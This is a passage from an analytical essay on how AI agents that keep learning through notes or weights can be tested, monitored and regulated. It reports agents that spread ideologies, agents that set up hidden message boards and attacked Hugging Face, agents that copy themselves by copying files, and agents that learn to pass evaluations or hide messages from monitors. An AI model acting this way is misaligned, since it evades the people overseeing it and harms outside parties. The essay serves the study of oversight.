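In Das and colleagues' tests, spreading the goal was only a means of achieving it later. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that agents actively promote to one another. Six agents shared a coding project, and one had a system prompt that gave it an ideology and the urge to spread it. At first, that agent could only send messages. The others could write to a memory file, and shortly before the end they learned that their context was about to be wiped. The paper counted an agent as converted if its final memory file clearly advocated the ideology.

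A love of whales spread well. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that had been writing cipher functions started planning a map of underwater listening stations. Harmful ideologies generally spread less well. Agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash adopted the idea that AI should dominate humans, but those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in the system prompt made agents almost immune. These results are fairly reassuring because the researchers had evolved the starting prompts over many rounds to spread as well as possible. They call the risk "real but currently limited". Das and colleagues expect inherited notes to be harder to guard against, because the second agent treats them as trusted records and doesn't need persuading.

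Agents have also left notes for one another without researchers planning it. In May 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a request in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own, and the notes gradually became a message board.

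A new version of the board appeared in July, during a test of hacking skills in which the agents couldn't solve some of the tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents wrote many messages as folder names. If an agent's container was reset, the agent lost its recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board.

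Later agents built on what earlier ones had left. About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder. The founder gave it a dossier of research on cheating the test, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of other agents. Many agents already wanted to cheat before they found the board, so the incident is better evidence that notes can pass on methods than that they can create new goals. But some agents' priorities did change. They volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

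### Copying an agent by copying its files

Another disadvantage of text memory is that an agent, or anyone else, can easily copy what the agent has become. *Personality Self-Replicators*, by a researcher who writes as Egg Syntax, describes this problem in OpenClaw agents. One agent differs from another in a handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, and the rest of the software is free to download. To copy itself, an agent rents a server, installs OpenClaw, uploads its files and starts the new copy. Current models can do all of this.

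Copying a large model is much harder. With 500 billion weights at two bytes each, the model takes up a terabyte. On a slow home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second, the two transfers take

text files: 400,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 0.04 seconds

weights: 8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000 = 800,000 seconds ≈ 9 days

Companies also guard the weights of their best models, whereas the text files may be on a user's laptop. The copied agent still needs a language model to run on, but it can rent access to one from a provider. If the provider blocks it, it can switch to another model, perhaps one with openly available weights.

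Egg Syntax thinks such agents would be closer to computer viruses than to an AI takeover. They might run scams, send spam and use up computing power. Companies could stop many of them by cutting off their servers, model accounts or sources of money. The greater concern is that the agents will evolve, because each copy can edit its own files and the copies best at spreading and staying online will become more common, whatever their makers intended.

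This counts against storing lessons as text. If the shop's agent learned through its weights, copying everything it had learned would normally require copying the weights, though there may be ways around that. *Persona self replication experiment* describes fine-tuning GPT-4o to support an "awakened" character from online communities, then having the character direct its own transfer into a fresh copy of GPT-4o and into a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The paper reports that this worked, and that the original had trouble telling the GPT-4o copy from itself. That is a loose test, but it suggests that a character can move between sets of weights through training, without anyone stealing a weight file.

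### Goals that spread without text

Text at least leaves evidence that an overseer can read. METR's investigators could read the agents' messages about the Hugging Face attack on the message board and work out who had given tasks to whom. But such evidence only helps if somebody acts on it. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's staff had connected unusual network activity to an improvised message board, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

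The habit of setting up such boards was harder to see because it was in the weights. OpenAI found that some models had occasionally learned during training to communicate through any shared system they could find, and that rewards had reinforced this. It discovered the pattern only after the attack, when it reviewed the models' written reasoning from earlier training. In one training run, the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, had risen sharply over time. If the models hadn't reasoned in words, OpenAI would have had much less to review.

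Continual learning could spread a goal in the same way. Suppose the refund agent's supplier trains the model on session 620 and similar conversations, and every shop that uses the model gets the new weights. All their agents might then be slightly biased towards customers and against checks, with no record of this in any file. Reading the conversations might not reveal the change either, since subliminal learning can pass on a trait through data that looks harmless.

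An agent may find this harder to do on purpose. Mallen points out that if a model learns from people's ratings, the agent can't directly send a message to its future self. It would have to behave in ways that both earn high ratings and teach the goal, and it might need many other sessions to cooperate. With a notes file, it can write the goal down. Text is therefore easier to use for a deliberate message, and also easier to inspect. Biddulph considered hidden messages in such text unlikely for now, but Mallen thinks agents may find them easy to write.

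Aether accepts that text makes self-copying easier, but is still more worried about goals that spread through shared memories people can't read. This concern seems reasonable for an agent like the shop's, because a company can restrict which servers its agent may use but can't act on a change in the agent's goals that it doesn't know about.

Mallen suggests giving groups of agents separate memories, so that a bad goal in one memory doesn't reach every agent, and monitoring the agents with a copy of the model that has no access to those memories. The copy hasn't read the line about protecting customers, so it has no reason to excuse a payment without a receipt. It also hasn't read that the courier confirmed the damage, so it may object to a correct refund. For the weights version, the equivalent monitor would use the release weights, θ₀, and the more the agent had learned, the less of its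 work the monitor would understand.

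## Testing and approving a system that keeps learning

The supplier presumably tested the refund agent before deploying it. Suppose the supplier sent it 1,000 messages from customers without receipts, and the agent turned down 990 of them. That result applies to an agent with the release weights and an empty notes file. By session 401, neither version of the agent still has both.

### Does a notes file make an old test result invalid?

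In his post on learning during deployment for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez says that an evaluation of a continually learning model has a half-life. His example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which passed a test of whether it refuses to write malware. Some users object to its refusals and say they are security professionals, which is often true. If CodeBot's weights update on whatever satisfies users, it learns that people who push back usually have a good reason, and it refuses less and less. The test result then no longer describes how CodeBot behaves, even though nobody attacked it.

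Barez doesn't apply this argument to text memory or document retrieval, because they don't change the weights and because someone can delete a harmful document.

Pacchiardi and colleagues, who include Barez, count stored memory as learning. They point out that current tests depend on a system responding the same way over time and to every user. An agent with a notes file can violate both conditions. Two shops could buy identical refund agents in March and find by June that the agents handle refunds quite differently.

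Barez's distinction works well for repair but not for testing. CodeBot could become less safe in the same way with fixed weights, by writing in its notes that users who claim to be security professionals usually are. SE-Agent refused far fewer malicious requests after it saved strategies from ordinary work, although only its memory and prompt had changed. With text memory, the old test result applies again if someone empties the file, but a shop that has used its agent for a year is unlikely to want to lose the agent's notes.

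Retesting after every change would take too much work. Suppose 500 shops use the notes version, and each shop's agent writes 500 notes. That makes 250,000 memory states, and sending 1,000 test messages to each would take 250 million messages. The weights version could need fewer tests. If the supplier trains one model for all the shops and updates it every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer, it has about 1,750 versions a year to test. That advantage disappears if every shop gets its own adapter.

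Testing each update is more realistic in a narrow field than for a general-purpose agent, which has far more tasks to test and may learn something different from each user. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for software that plans how a car drives, scores a series of weight updates against the deployed version. It counts the cases in which an update made the driving worse, reports the worst stage in the series, and repeats the training with a different random seed to separate the effect of the updates' order from chance.

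### Testing where the learning leads

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose testing the paths that a system can take as it learns. They describe its behaviour at any point by its capabilities, meaning what it can do, and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do, such as how readily it refuses. Their proposal works roughly like this:

1. Put copies of the system in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and give each copy a long series of sessions. Evaluators can script the messages, have simulated users react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next.
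2. Give it feedback from fixed rules, simulated people or its own reflection, and let it update its notes or weights as it would in real use.
3. At regular intervals, suspend the learning and test the system's capabilities and propensities. Then let it continue.
4. Use the results from all the copies to estimate which kinds of behaviour the system can develop, and how often it develops bad ones.
5. Train a monitor on these records. Given the system's current state and upcoming inputs, the monitor forecasts how the system will behave later and how uncertain that forecast is.
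6. After release, use the monitor to warn when a deployed copy seems to be heading for trouble or has become hard to predict.

Suspending learning during tests stops the agent from learning from them. Barez warns that a continuously evaluated system may learn to pass evaluations instead of to be safe. The refund agent, for example, might write a note to answer strictly when messages are short and oddly uniform.

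For the refund agent, the supplier could run 200 simulated shops for 1,000 sessions each, pausing each one every 100 sessions to send 100 test messages about missing receipts. This would take 200,000 test messages, a small fraction of the 250 million needed to test every state. Some problems still wouldn't show up, because capabilities and propensities are broad traits and don't capture a single stored fact, such as a customer's billing details.

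The paper by Pacchiardi and colleagues is a proposal and reports no experiments. The closest precedent it cites for the monitor is a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues, which predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within one context window. Forecasting what an agent will do after months of taking notes is much harder.

### Why the forecasts might fail

A forecast is only useful if systems that start out nearly alike stay nearly alike. In chaotic systems such as the weather, they don't. A small initial difference d₀ grows roughly as

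d(t) ≈ d₀ · e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets the rate of growth. If λ were 0.05 per session, the difference between two copies of the refund agent would double about every 14 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only

ln(10) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 46 sessions

Nobody has measured λ for an agent like this. One word in a note could plausibly determine whether retrieval loads it, and one early refund could change the notes that follow. Shao and colleagues' simulated shop agent became much less safe soon after a single unreasonable refund, but this is only suggestive evidence.

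Pacchiardi and colleagues say that one pair of runs that start almost identically and end far apart would be enough to show this sensitivity. With a language model, random word choices can separate even two identical copies, so the tester would have to fix those choices or compare many pairs. Showing that an agent isn't sensitive is much harder, because it requires a guarantee about every state the agent could reach.

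A system may also settle into one of several end states, called attractors in the study of dynamical systems. One refund agent might meet several fraudsters in its first week, write strict notes and grow steadily stricter. Another might get top ratings for quick refunds and grow laxer. If the simulated customers in the sandbox all push the agent towards strictness, the supplier will not see that it can also become lax.

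One run that settles somewhere new is enough to show that another end state exists, but no number of good runs can show that there are no others. If all 200 simulated shops end well, the supplier can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of such runs end badly, since

0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

With 10,000 real shops, that still allows for up to 150 bad agents, even if real customers behave just like the simulated ones. Unlike those simulated customers, an attacker may look for a rare series of messages that leads to a bad end state.

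Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers may be able to design around both obstacles. They suggest update rules that shrink small differences instead of amplifying them. Software could also limit how much experience an agent accumulates, or pause and roll back its learning when the monitor can no longer predict the agent's behavior. Barez suggests limiting how far a system may drift from its tested state and retesting it if it exceeds the limit. That drift would be hard to measure in a notes file, because a measure of semantic drift can miss a reversed rule.

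### What a tester can do with a memory file

A tester can copy a notes file and run tests on the copy while the real agent keeps working. They can also empty the file, edit it, or swap it for another agent's. Suppose the agent at a shop's Leeds branch pays too many refunds and the one at its Bristol branch doesn't. The tester can load the Leeds notes into a copy of the Bristol agent. If that copy starts paying too many refunds, the notes are probably responsible. If it doesn't, the tester can look at the branches' instructions, tools or customers instead.

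Comparing an agent's results with and without its notes also shows whether the notes are worth keeping. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of related tasks and measured what they learned separately from what their models could already do. Agents often read too much into their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had learned. Agents that simply learned from earlier material in the context window did better than those with dedicated memory systems.

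Some tests can take place in live service. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning systems should keep learning, describes how the ride-hailing company Lyft alternates between policies in production to measure their effects. The shop could switch every hour between this month's notes and last month's, and compare how often the agent pays without a receipt. The shop would learn more about real customers this way than in a sandbox, but some of them would be served by an agent using the worse set of notes.

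The supplier can also run versions of most of these tests on weights by copying a checkpoint, going back to the release weights, or alternating between two checkpoints. But it can't change one lesson, leave everything else as it was, and run the test again.

Before release, the supplier has no real memory to test. Simulated customers could fill a notes file overnight, but a file that a shop has used for a year might contain half-finished cases, two contradictory notes about the same courier and a rule left over from a Christmas sale. This kind of mess is hard to invent convincingly, and testers may not think to include the combination of notes that causes harm. A thin or overly tidy memory might also help an agent recognise that it is being tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a system that notices this could behave strategically.

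The supplier could instead borrow notes from shops that used the previous version, if the shops agreed and someone removed customers' personal details. Those notes would be realistic, but the new model might take different notes in the same situations.

### Checking the notes and then freezing them

Another option is to stop the agent from learning after the test. Nguyen, Desai and colleagues (2025) tried this in *VerificAgent* with an agent that operates Microsoft's online Office programs by looking at the screen and clicking. Experts wrote initial guidance, and the agent then practised on 50 tasks. After each task, software analysed what had happened and added the lessons to a memory. Experts corrected or deleted wrong entries with help from an AI tool. The agent then used the resulting memory on new tasks but could not change it.

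On 36 PowerPoint tasks, an agent based on OpenAI's computer-use model got these results:

| What the agent had | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance or memory | 9 | 25% |
| Guidance and unchecked memory | 17 | 47.2% |
| Guidance and checked memory | 19 | about 52% |

(The task counts are worked out from the percentages.) Most of the improvement came before anyone checked the memory, and some of it may have come from the experts' guidance, which the study didn't test separately. With checking, the agent completed only two more tasks, which could easily be chance. Checking may have had little room to help, since most of the remaining failures came from the agent carrying out a correct plan badly.

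Nguyen and colleagues tested the check as a safety measure by giving the system 60 malicious instructions, such as one to never ask permission before deleting old versions of files. Automatic filters kept 47 out of memory, and the reviewers removed the other 13. However, an instruction counted as getting through only if at most two characters had changed, so the filters may have let through reworded versions that nobody counted.

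With the AI tool, experienced reviewers checked 50 entries in about seven minutes, or 8.4 seconds each, compared with an hour using spreadsheets. At that speed, a reviewer could check 300 of the refund agent's notes in 42 minutes. Nguyen and colleagues don't know whether the speed would hold for memories of more than 200 entries, and they warn that a deployed assistant might write thousands a day. Even at 8.4 seconds each, checking 2,000 new entries a day would take more than four and a half hours.

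Freezing the memory removes a major reason test results go out of date, because the agent keeps using the notes that the reviewers approved. It also stops the agent from learning anything else, and Nguyen and colleagues don't measure how much is lost as a result. In the earlier example of the refund agent, freezing its notes after session 399 would have prevented the lawyer rule, but also the 270 later notes unrelated to it.

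*When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about robots and other agents that act in physical or simulated environments. A check that rejects every update looks perfect if evaluators count only the harmful updates it lets through, so they also need to count the useful ones it blocks.

The shop could compromise by letting a copy of the agent collect new notes, then reviewing, testing and releasing them once a month. Each release would need a temporary approval. *R-BED* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI systems, gives each approval an expiry date, conditions that end it early and a plan for monitoring, but doesn't require evaluators to keep rerunning every test. For the shop, a new model or a new kind of note could end the approval, while a change to the opening hours wouldn't. The agent would be up to a month behind, though, which could be a problem if a product recall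 started the day after a release.

### What the law requires after release

Laws on AI often treat a model as a finished product. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025), a law professor, explains how responsibility changes when a model keeps learning. In his example, a developer prevents its model from discriminating by race, another company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally retrains it through daily use until it discriminates. The agent caused the change but may be the least able to detect it. Regulators could monitor every user's copy, but that could seriously invade users' privacy.

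The European Union's AI Act has some rules for systems that keep learning. The strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment and credit checks but not ordinary shop refunds. So suppose that the refund agent's supplier also sells a hiring agent, which ranks job applicants and keeps notes on how its recommendations turned out. The supplier must show that this agent meets the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. Four provisions are especially relevant:

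| Provision | What it provides | The hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12, logging | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help identify risks or substantial modifications | A log of the notes it wrote and loaded would help, though the article doesn't mention memory |
| Article 15(4), feedback loops | If a system keeps learning, its design must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs affect its future inputs | It recommends graduates of one university, the company hires them, and it notes that good employees come from there |
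| Article 3(23), substantial modification | This is an unplanned change that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose | It starts to rank applicants by a rule that nobody assessed |
| Article 43(4), new assessment | A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but learning doesn't count as one if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them | It learns only in ways that the supplier planned for |

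Companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. If the hiring agent wrote a bad note eight months ago, the logs needed to trace its source may already be gone.

These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

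High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. If learning from experience doesn't count as a design change, a hiring agent that a private company starts using in November 2027 could keep learning for years without coming under the high-risk rules.

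The United States has a more developed procedure for medical software. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one. The FDA's guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer of software that reads X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release each update only if it passes a specified accuracy test.

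Such a plan works better for a regular update with a clear test than for an agent that can write anything in its notes. The supplier could plan for the hiring agent to store interview times and applicants' contact preferences, but it couldn't list every conclusion the agent might reach about what makes a good employee.

### Does a changed memory file count as a changed system?

Under the EU's AI Act, a change to a memory file can probably count as a substantial modification, depending on what the change does. Article 3(23) refers to a change to the AI system, which is broader than the model's weights. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, suggests guidance that would cover fine-tuning, new data sources and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities. It doesn't discuss memory files specifically, but a note loaded into the context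 window can have much the same effect as a new line in the system prompt.

If a hiring agent saves a note that an applicant prefers morning interviews, that shouldn't matter legally. A note saying "Rank people with career gaps lower" might, because it could make the agent less accurate or cause it to discriminate against parents who took time off. A weight update that taught the agent the same rule should get the same legal treatment, although an assessor would have a much harder time finding it.

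The exception for continued learning could cover either version. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which doesn't limit it to weights. The provider must have determined the changes in advance and had them assessed. A vague statement that the agent will learn from experience probably wouldn't be enough. The supplier would have a better case if it built the software to allow only certain kinds of notes and limited how far the rankings could change. Such limits on results could also work for the weights version, where nobody can list what each update taught.

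Companies can't yet be sure which changes count as a substantial modification. A working group of businesses says in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that the definition is still vague, and as of June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still working on guidance. It's also unclear who would be responsible if the company's recruiters taught the hiring agent a bad rule through their corrections. Anyone other than the original provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations, but the recruiters may not know that the agent wrote the rule down.

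Small changes create another gap. The agent could write 300 notes, none of which is a substantial modification by itself, and end up ranking people very differently. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks of whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, weighed against the extra work for companies. It generally favours leaving routine updates alone. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the series, though CERRE says the views are the author's own.)

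An update to one system can also cause problems in another that nobody changed. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm about a patient. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, and its estimates improve. But the alarm system wasn't tested with the new estimates, so its warnings may get worse. The same could happen if the hiring agent shared its notes with an agent that decides on promotions.

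Even when a change requires a new assessment, EU product guidance says companies needn't repeat tests for aspects the change doesn't affect. With a notes file, the subject of the new notes may not be a reliable guide to which tests can be skipped. The note about a user who liked to skim novels, for example, made an agent less careful with a product catalogue.

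## Deciding what to store as text and what to train into weights

The supplier can combine the notes and weights versions of the refund agent by keeping some lessons in a file and training others into the weights. When deciding where each lesson goes, the supplier considers ease of oversight, but also how well the agent works, what each reply costs, how soon the lesson takes effect, and whether it survives a switch to a new model.

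### Which lessons suit which storage

A fact about a customer, such as her new address, belongs in text because it may change next month, she may ask the shop to delete it, and no other shop should see it. It is also poor training material. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay arguing that good notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, points out that even a month's record of one job is very little data for fine-tuning. If each shop had its own weights, the supplier would also have to repeat each shop's training for every new model.

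Harrington and colleagues tested how eight learning methods cope with changing facts, starting from a model with 8 billion weights. They used Wikipedia statements that had changed between monthly copies and others that hadn't. GEPA, the prompt optimiser, learned the changed facts best, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 (out of 1) because its edits to the prompt also damaged what was already there. Self-distillation here meant training the weights while keeping the model close to its earlier predictions, and its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. A notes file with separate entries should avoid much of this damage, because one customer's address can be changed without rewriting another's.

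A working procedure, such as how to look up a parcel in the courier's system, also suits text, and that text can be a program. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) lists Voyager, an agent that builds a library of skills it can run. Fewer people can read a program than a note, but the shop can test the program separately from the agent.

Both kinds of storage can work for procedures. Harrington and colleagues gave agents chains of tasks in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A playbook of written advice raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-weight model rose from 0% to 40% after fine-tuning on successful runs by a stronger agent. (The models and the source of the lessons differ, so this doesn't show which storage is better.)

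If an agent uses a procedure in nearly every session, training it into the weights avoids loading the same instructions each time. But if the procedure involves a courier's website and the courier redesigns it, the supplier has to train the model again, whereas someone could correct a single step in written instructions.

A change in how the agent treats people, such as the lawyer rule or being less helpful to customers who write in broken English, needs the closest review. The agent should write such a change down as a proposal and wait for approval. Training directly on its conversations skips that step. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that developers can choose training material carefully before release, but an agent that learns on the job gets its material from the job, which may reward the wrong things. For instance, people who bill by the hour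 can become less honest about their time.

One exception is broad traits that the supplier wants the agent to keep under pressure. An agent can ignore a note telling it to be honest, so it makes sense to train honesty into the weights and test it before release. Aether suggests that, if the weights keep changing, developers could repeat a small amount of this character training before each daily release.

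Skills that are hard to put into words, such as spotting a forged receipt in a photo, are better suited to weights. In another of Harrington and colleagues' tests, the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The clues are weak, and the model started at about 50% accuracy. With self-distillation, accuracy on later years rose to about 62%. GEPA added generic advice on financial analysis, and accuracy on those years fell.

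The supplier can judge a skill like this only by its results, but it can limit how the agent uses the skill. A separate model could look at the receipt and return only the probability that it is forged. A written rule would then require a member of staff to check any receipt with a probability above 90%. Anyone could read and change that rule, even though the way the model recognises forgeries would remain unreadable.

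### The case for making text the default

Aether argues that whichever approach comes first may last. If the first agents that can handle months of work keep their memories in text, developers will build software that relies on text and find ways for agents to share notes, and engineers will read those notes to find out why an agent failed. A later method that stores lessons in weights would then have to work well enough to make up for losing these benefits. Aether makes the same argument about the chain of thought, where readable reasoning is already useful enough that an opaque replacement would need to be much better.

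This seems right but incomplete, because switching is mostly a one-time cost, while better performance brings in money every month. If the refund agent's supplier spent $600,000 on new tools and earned an extra $50,000 a month from weight updates, it would recover the cost in a year. A new competitor would have no old tools to replace. Early habits might therefore delay a switch without preventing it. A delay could still be valuable if researchers used the time to get better at reading weight updates.

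Storing memories as text also doesn't guarantee that people can read them. *Prosaic Continual Learning* sketches a way to train models to write better notes. One copy of the model finishes a task and writes notes, a fresh copy uses them on the same, similar and unrelated tasks, and the reward depends on both copies' results minus a penalty for length. According to the essay, this could produce very dense notes that are hard to read. If only agents read the notes, the tools built around them would work just as well with a private shorthand. So Aether's argument depends on people continuing to use the notes for their own work, such as debugging.

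Improving text memory so that developers choose it over weight changes also makes agents more capable, which is a further drawback. Aether thinks anyone working on this should be able to explain why the gain in safety justifies any acceleration in AI capabilities.

### Can text carry enough?

*Prosaic Continual Learning* estimates how long notes could last with some invented figures. Suppose the context window holds a million tokens and the agent needs half of it for the current task. If the agent does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, the space lasts for

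500,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

By then the developer may have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and shorten them. Longer documentation stays on disk, and the agent opens it when needed. Weights change only when the developer trains the next general model. According to the essay, this arrangement is enough for most jobs at a particular company.

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* and the discussion below it, Steven Byrnes argues that no amount of text is enough for what he considers real continual learning. He imagines a model whose training data contains no linear algebra but which has several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books.

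Byrnes's reason is that a model processes text through a fixed number of layers, each building on the one below, and starts again from the bottom layer for every new token. He thinks linear algebra is too long a chain of ideas to work through in one pass, since understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If the model writes notes to itself, it has to read them "with fresh eyes" too, so they are just more text to understand. A human student succeeds because studying changes her brain, and after a few weeks she can understand the textbook.

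A commenter replies that notes are more useful than Byrnes suggests. Each written token carries the result of a full pass back to the bottom layer, so a well-chosen explanation could let the next pass start further ahead, and reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit itself. Byrnes answers that even a very good textbook couldn't explain eigenvectors within one pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. Nobody has run the experiment, so both positions rest on reasoning about the architecture and on impressions of current models.

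Even if Byrnes is right, an ordinary job may not need this kind of learning. He says that someone who had read 2 billion lines of code could do an eight-hour programming task without learning anything new. The refund agent already understands receipts, couriers and lawyers, so it only needs notes on how this shop handles them. The limit would matter most for agents that invent new scientific ideas. The commenter doubts it would hold back even AI research, where many improvements need little new theory.

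Harrington and colleagues found a more practical weakness when they trained the 8-billion-weight model on three unrelated tasks in turn: using tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. With GEPA, the financial score rose by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology training. Only self-distillation finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks. They concluded that changing prompts isn't enough by itself in most of their settings.

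That conclusion applies to a small model with one evolving prompt or playbook, and less to text memory in general. A developer could save the financial prompt and reload it for financial questions, which would recover the lost skill as long as the software recognised the task. The predictions from annual reports are a stronger case for training weights, because in that task the useful lesson was never added to the prompt.

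### Where a person can step in

Several designs mix text and weights. They differ in how long a person can still read a lesson or refuse it:

| Design | Where someone can read the lesson | When someone can refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Text first, then training on reviewed notes | In the notes, until training | Before training |
| Removable adapters | In the training data | Before training, or later by removing the whole adapter |
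| Safety-relevant lessons in text, others in weights | In the notes, for the safety-relevant ones | At any time, by deleting the note |
| Weight updates released as tested snapshots | In the training data | Before release, if a test reveals it |
| Updated model advises and original model acts | In the advice | Before the original model receives the advice |

In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) outline a version of the first design. The agent stores new experience in a long-term memory and uses it immediately. Occasionally, after enough has built up, the developer or the system itself trains useful parts of that memory into the core model. They include this training step because a memory that only grows becomes slow and expensive, while heavy compression loses information. Their proposal doesn't require a person to review the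 memory, and it allows memories stored as numbers, so a developer who wants oversight has to add both a human review and a requirement that memories be text.

One way to do the training is to have the model teach itself. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a "teacher" copy sees a task together with an expert's demonstration, and a "student" copy sees only the task. The student writes an answer, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's. With a reviewed note m instead of the demonstration, the aim would be

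p(· | θ new, x) ≈ p(· | θ old, m, x)

so that the new model behaves without the note as the old one did with it. This takes about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning.

The formula also shows why training can teach more than is written in the note. The student copies every change the note causes in the teacher's behavior, including changes the reviewer never considered. For example, it could learn from the note about skimming novels to be careless with product catalogues. Slides from a *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025) also point out that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

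After training, the approved note may still be on file, but it only records what the reviewer intended. Deleting it no longer removes the habit, and editing it may make it conflict with the weights. The supplier should therefore keep the checkpoint from before the training and compare both models on messages unrelated to the note, where any consistent difference is a change the reviewer didn't approve.

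Keeping only the safety-relevant lessons in text avoids this problem for the lessons that matter most. Aether would like researchers to combine prompt optimisation with reinforcement learning in this way, since prompts alone often earn less reward. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods, though for performance and not for oversight. GEPA first improves a set of four or eight prompts. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights six times while the model uses those prompts, and the cycle repeats.

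On tasks in code, maths and fact-checking, the combination matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone using between a third and about 70% of the training steps. Its estimated ceiling was also higher on all three, for example 25.0% against 17.3% in fact-checking. At the same reward, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's, with up to 70% less KL divergence (a measure of how much two models' outputs differ). This is encouraging because it means that putting more of the learning into text can also improve performance.

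But a small average difference doesn't rule out a bad lesson. Suppose an update raises the refund agent's chance of paying a customer who mentions a lawyer from 5% to 95%. The divergence on that decision is

0.95 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 2.65

which is large. If such customers appear in one conversation in 500 and nothing else changes, the average is only about 0.005. A limit on the average would miss the rule. A limit on each conversation could catch it.

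The method also doesn't sort lessons by how much they matter for safety. Rewarding a lawyer session could put the rule into the prompt, the weights or both. To keep refund rules in text, the supplier would have to recognise every session that teaches one and remove it from the data for the weight updates. Session 400 would be hard to recognise because it looks like excellent customer service.

Developers can be less selective about what they train into weights if they test each new version before deploying it. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, large developers already work this way. They collect feedback, fine-tune a new version, evaluate it and then deploy it. The test result holds until the next update. Collecting a whole batch before training also helps against attackers, because a filter may detect a pattern across 200 planted conversations that it would miss in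 each one. However, this process slows learning. According to *Continual Learning in Token Space*, developers can't repeat the heavy data curation, oversight and evaluation of normal training each time an agent learns something. Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer shows that automated tests can keep up with faster updates, but five hours leaves a person little time to read the data.

In the last design, also Aether's idea, the supplier lets one copy of the model learn freely in its weights but doesn't let it serve customers. This copy writes a short set of general instructions, and the original model follows them. The lawyer rule could have an effect only through those instructions, so a reviewer would have a chance to see it. The original model wouldn't gain skills that are hard to put into words, and the copy might hide a message in the text. Aether is unsure how promising the approach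 is.

### If less readable methods perform better

A shop comparing refund agents can easily see how many cases each one resolves and what it costs. It is much harder to tell how easily someone could find a bad rule in an agent a year from now, so a supplier whose agent learns through opaque updates may win the contract by resolving a few more cases. But the shop pays for wrong refunds, and a company that buys a hiring agent may have to explain the agent's rankings. These customers have a reason to pay for readable memory, though they will probably do so only after an expensive mistake or under a legal duty.

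Developers could soon face pressure to let AI learn through weight changes. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that this kind of continual learning may be closer than people commonly assume, and an article in Lawfare argues that the incentives to develop learning after release are strong. Aether also asks what would happen if developers of openly available models released agents whose weights could drift without limit. If those agents were much more capable, companies that had held back might feel forced to follow.

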